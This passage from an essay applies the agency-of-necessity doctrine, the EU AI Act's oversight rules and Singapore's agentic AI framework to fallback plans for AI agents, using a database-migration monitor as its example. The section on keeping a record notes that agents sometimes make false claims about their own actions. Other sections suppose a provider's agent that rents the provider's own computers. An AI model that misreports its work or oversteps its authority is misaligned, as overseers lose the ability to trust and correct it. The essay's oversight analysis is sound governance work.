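A railway failed to meet these conditions in the Court of Appeal's *B. Springer v. Great Western Railway Company* (1920), which lawyers usually cite by its 1921 report. LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law* (2021), a student essay, gives the facts. The railway had agreed to carry Springer's tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London, by ship to Weymouth and then by train. Bad weather delayed the ship by three days. The railway's staff at Weymouth were on strike, and casual workers took another two days to unload the ship. By then some of the tomatoes had gone bad. The railway decided that the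 load wouldn't reach Covent Garden market in saleable condition, and sold it without asking Springer.

Springer won damages because the railway could have asked him for instructions when the ship arrived, and it had two days to do so. The tomatoes were spoiling, and the railway may well have been trying to limit his loss, but that wasn't enough to excuse it.

Being unable to reach the owner isn't enough either. During the First World War, a London dealer was holding furs for a Romanian buyer who had paid most of the price. The German occupation of Romania cut off communication, and the dealer eventually sold the furs. A court ruled against him in 1924. It found that the sale was unnecessary, because the buyer had been willing to wait and the furs were gaining value, and that the dealer had not acted in good faith.

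In a 1989 House of Lords case about medical treatment without consent, Lord Goff drew on these commercial cases and set further limits. A person may not step in when someone more suitable is available and willing, or act against the known wishes of the person they are helping. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim should do only what is reasonably required before the patient wakes and can be consulted.

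Lawyers disagree about how coherent the doctrine is. The UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012) explains that the doctrine's strict limits apply when the agent commits the owner to a deal with a third party. A carrier that only looks after goods left in its possession can often recover its costs under different rules. In an 1874 case, a railway recovered the cost of stabling a horse that nobody had collected, even though there was no emergency and the railway was in contact with the owner.

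### Why software can't rely on the doctrine

Agency of necessity gives authority to a legal person, meaning someone who can owe duties and be sued. A program can do neither, and it has no good faith for a court to examine. If a contractor were running the migration for the shop and its software improvised a restore, the contractor, as a legal person, might try to rely on the doctrine. It is unclear how a court would respond, but the court would presumably examine what the contractor's staff knew and did.

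A Singapore case shows how this can work for a fallback written in advance. In April 2017, a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left a trading firm's program without normal price data. The program instead used a price its programmer had set in advance, 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the resulting trades, but in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that it had no right to. The majority examined the programmer's state of mind to decide whether the firm had knowingly exploited a mistake. A dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts.

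A properly approved plan doesn't need agency of necessity, because its authority comes from the approval. The doctrine is closer to a defence of an improvised fallback. Even so, its conditions are a good test for gates:

| Condition for a human agent | What it suggests for a gate |
|---|---|
| The principal can't practicably be reached | Start calling when trouble first appears, and try everyone who could decide |
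| The action is necessary | Check that no milder action would be enough |
| The agent acts in good faith | Keep the decision away from anyone who profits from the action |
| The principal hasn't forbidden it | Treat the list of forbidden actions as binding in an emergency |
| The agent does no more than is needed until the principal can decide | End or limit the action when a person takes over |

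Under the database plan, the monitor tries to reach only the engineer before it pauses writes. This is acceptable because anyone can lift the pause. If the company pre-authorised a restore, the monitor should first try to reach the deputy and the night desk too, because they could prevent the loss of good orders.

The good-faith condition would matter if a cloud provider supplied an agent that responded to every overload by renting more of the provider's computers. That provider shouldn't also choose what triggers the plan.

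Vollans adds that a third party can't rely on an agent's own claim to have authority. Similarly, a cloud provider shouldn't delete a customer's data just because an agent says there is an emergency. It could ask for proof of the customer's approval, as merchants do with signed payment mandates.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in the electricity supply. That class might include an agent that reconnects customers after a power cut, but probably not an online shop's migration agent.

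Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state (*Article 14 human oversight*). Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support (*EU AI Act human oversight*).

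Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, but doesn't require them or specify who should approve them.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July, just before that deadline. The Council of the European Union (2026) gives the new dates:

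- **2 December 2027** for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure
- **2 August 2028** for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices

The reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

A type of system already on the market before its date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. This rule only partly addresses drift. A system whose use has tripled since its launch keeps its exemption as long as its design stays the same. A company might also put off repairing a faulty fallback if it feared the repair would count as a significant change.

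### Can a standing approval count as oversight?

A standing approval alone probably can't satisfy Article 14. An overseer has to be able to reject the system's output "in any particular situation", and Reyes's consent on Monday doesn't let him do that on Tuesday night. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

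For most other systems, the Act doesn't require fresh approval of every action. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a company could let an agent act within approved limits while a trained person watches and can stop it. Even the stop button depends on a plan, made in advance, for what the system will do when someone presses it.

The difficult case is a fallback that runs because nobody answered. Nobody is overseeing the system then, even if someone carefully approved the plan beforehand. The company would have a better argument that it had met its oversight duties if it kept a staffed rota, so that an unanswered call was a rare failure, and if the fallback only moved the system to a safe state. Those duties don't apply yet, so courts and regulators haven't had a chance to settle the question.

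### Singapore's guidance on agents

In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework specifically for AI agents, which is guidance rather than law. According to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the digital ministry (MDDI), organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required".

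The framework therefore combines approval given in advance with fresh approval at checkpoints. For the database, the pause could fall within the limits set beforehand, while the restore would be a checkpoint.

Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* reports that the framework recommends dividing duties among decision-makers, product teams and security teams, and using contracts with outside companies to settle security, performance and data protection. The framework also recommends regular audits of human approval, partly because of automation bias, which Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore agentic AI framework* mentions too. An audit could insert a few requests that should be rejected and count how many the reviewers approve.

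### The record of the night

These rules help little if nobody can establish what happened. Agents sometimes make false claims about their own actions, so the monitor should write the record and the agent should have no permission to change it. The monitor needs to save each entry before the next step begins, in case the system fails partway through.

Here is what the record might contain if the deputy answered the phone at 03:32:

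| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Plan version | Version 4, valid from 02:00 to 06:00 on 14 October | Whether the monitor ran the plan that Reyes approved |
| Approver | Daniel Reyes, 13 October, with the list of risks he was shown | What he accepted on the company's behalf |
| Trigger reading | 03:10: 74 mismatched orders in 10,000 | Whether the plan was needed on the evidence available |
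| Gate results | Second check: 69 in 10,000. Pages at 03:10 and 03:15, no answer by 03:20 | Whether the plan was allowed to run |
| Action | 03:20: database read-only, old connections closed, test write refused | Whether the monitor did what the plan permitted and nothing more |
| Notification | 03:20: messages sent to four recipients. 03:32: deputy acknowledges | When a person took control |

The monitor should also record routine readings on quiet nights. Otherwise, if the plan fails to run when it is needed, there may be no evidence of why.

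The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a dispute, since English law generally allows six years to sue for breach of contract.

Suppose the cause turns out to be dummy customers that made both checks give wrong results. By 03:32 the pause has turned away about 360 orders. If the list of risks shown to Reyes included this risk, he accepted it for the company, and the company should bear the loss without blaming anyone. If Olsen's team had seen the problem in a rehearsal and left it off the list, the team is responsible.

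If the deputy took control at 03:32 but didn't reopen the shop until 06:32, another 5,400 orders would be lost. The monitor wouldn't open the holding queue at 05:20, because a person would be in control. The deputy would be responsible for most of that loss, unless nobody had trained them to reopen the shop.

The record might instead show that the monitor ran version 3, which didn't close old connections, so the migration agent went on damaging orders during the pause. Reyes had approved version 4, which would have stopped the damage. In that case, whoever failed to install version 4 has the most to explain.
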